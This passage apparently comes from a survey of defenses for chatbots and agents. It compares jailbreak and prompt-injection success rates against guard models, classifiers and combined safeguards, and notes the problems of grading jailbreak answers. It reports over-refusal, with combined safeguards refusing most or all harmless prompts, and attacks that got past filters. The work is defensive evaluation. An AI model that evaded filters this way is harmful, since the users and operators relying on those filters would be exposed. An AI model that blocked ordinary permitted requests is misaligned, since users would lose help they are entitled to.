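The evidence that the safeguards interact is stronger for harmless requests, where no attack adds randomness. When the safeguards were tested separately, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of 100 harmless prompts. The full combination refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had caused the system to refuse. On Llama-2, all 300 attacks on the full combination failed, but the combination also refused every harmless prompt, half of which the model would have refused without any safeguards.

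A second automated attack, with a thirtieth of the search effort, succeeded 19% of the time against Vicuna with the guard model and 22% of the time with no protection. The guard model therefore seems to account for very little of the 81% failure rate that Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, although attacks on the safeguards had a head start from prompts found against the unprotected model. An operator who tested only the first attack would have concluded that the guard model gave almost complete protection.

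### Measuring success without a correct label

Researchers can count a text classifier's errors by comparing its outputs with the correct labels, but to count successful jailbreaks they must decide whether each answer is harmful enough. Sharma and colleagues use a language model to list the details a harmful answer would contain and count how many appear. They chose to require half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, and a different cutoff would give different success rates.

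The automated graders make mistakes too. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave their grader identical inputs twice, its verdict changed in 4.7% of cases. One of the two authors also judged 80 answers on which repeated grading had been unanimous, and agreed with 79% of the verdicts. Errors this large don't matter for a fall from 74% to 3%, but they could hide or create a difference of a few points between two filters.

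A jailbreak can also get past a filter and still produce a poor answer. Cunningham and colleagues used difficult science questions to test two attacks of a kind that had evaded the earlier classifiers. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without the attacks, and 32.3% and 49% with them. This loss of quality limits attackers much as the requirement to preserve meaning limits word substitutions, so a test should measure how useful the answer is as well as whether the filter missed it.

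Many detectors from earlier sections have no direct equivalent for chatbots. WDR, sharpness and the confidence check all measure how strongly a model favors one label, and a chatbot's answer has no label. Probes are closer to RDE because both use the victim model's internal features, but probes are trained on harmful examples, while RDE flags texts unlike the training data.

Prompt injection is easier to score, because a test can check whether the agent took the forbidden action and whether it finished the user's task. Task completion is the nearest equivalent to accuracy under attack. In the adaptive tests on AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini completed 49.1% of tasks with CAD and 42.1% without it, so removing sentences made the agent both safer and more useful under attack. On AgentDyn, CAD also prevented attacks, but it lowered task completion from 30.3% to 18.5%.
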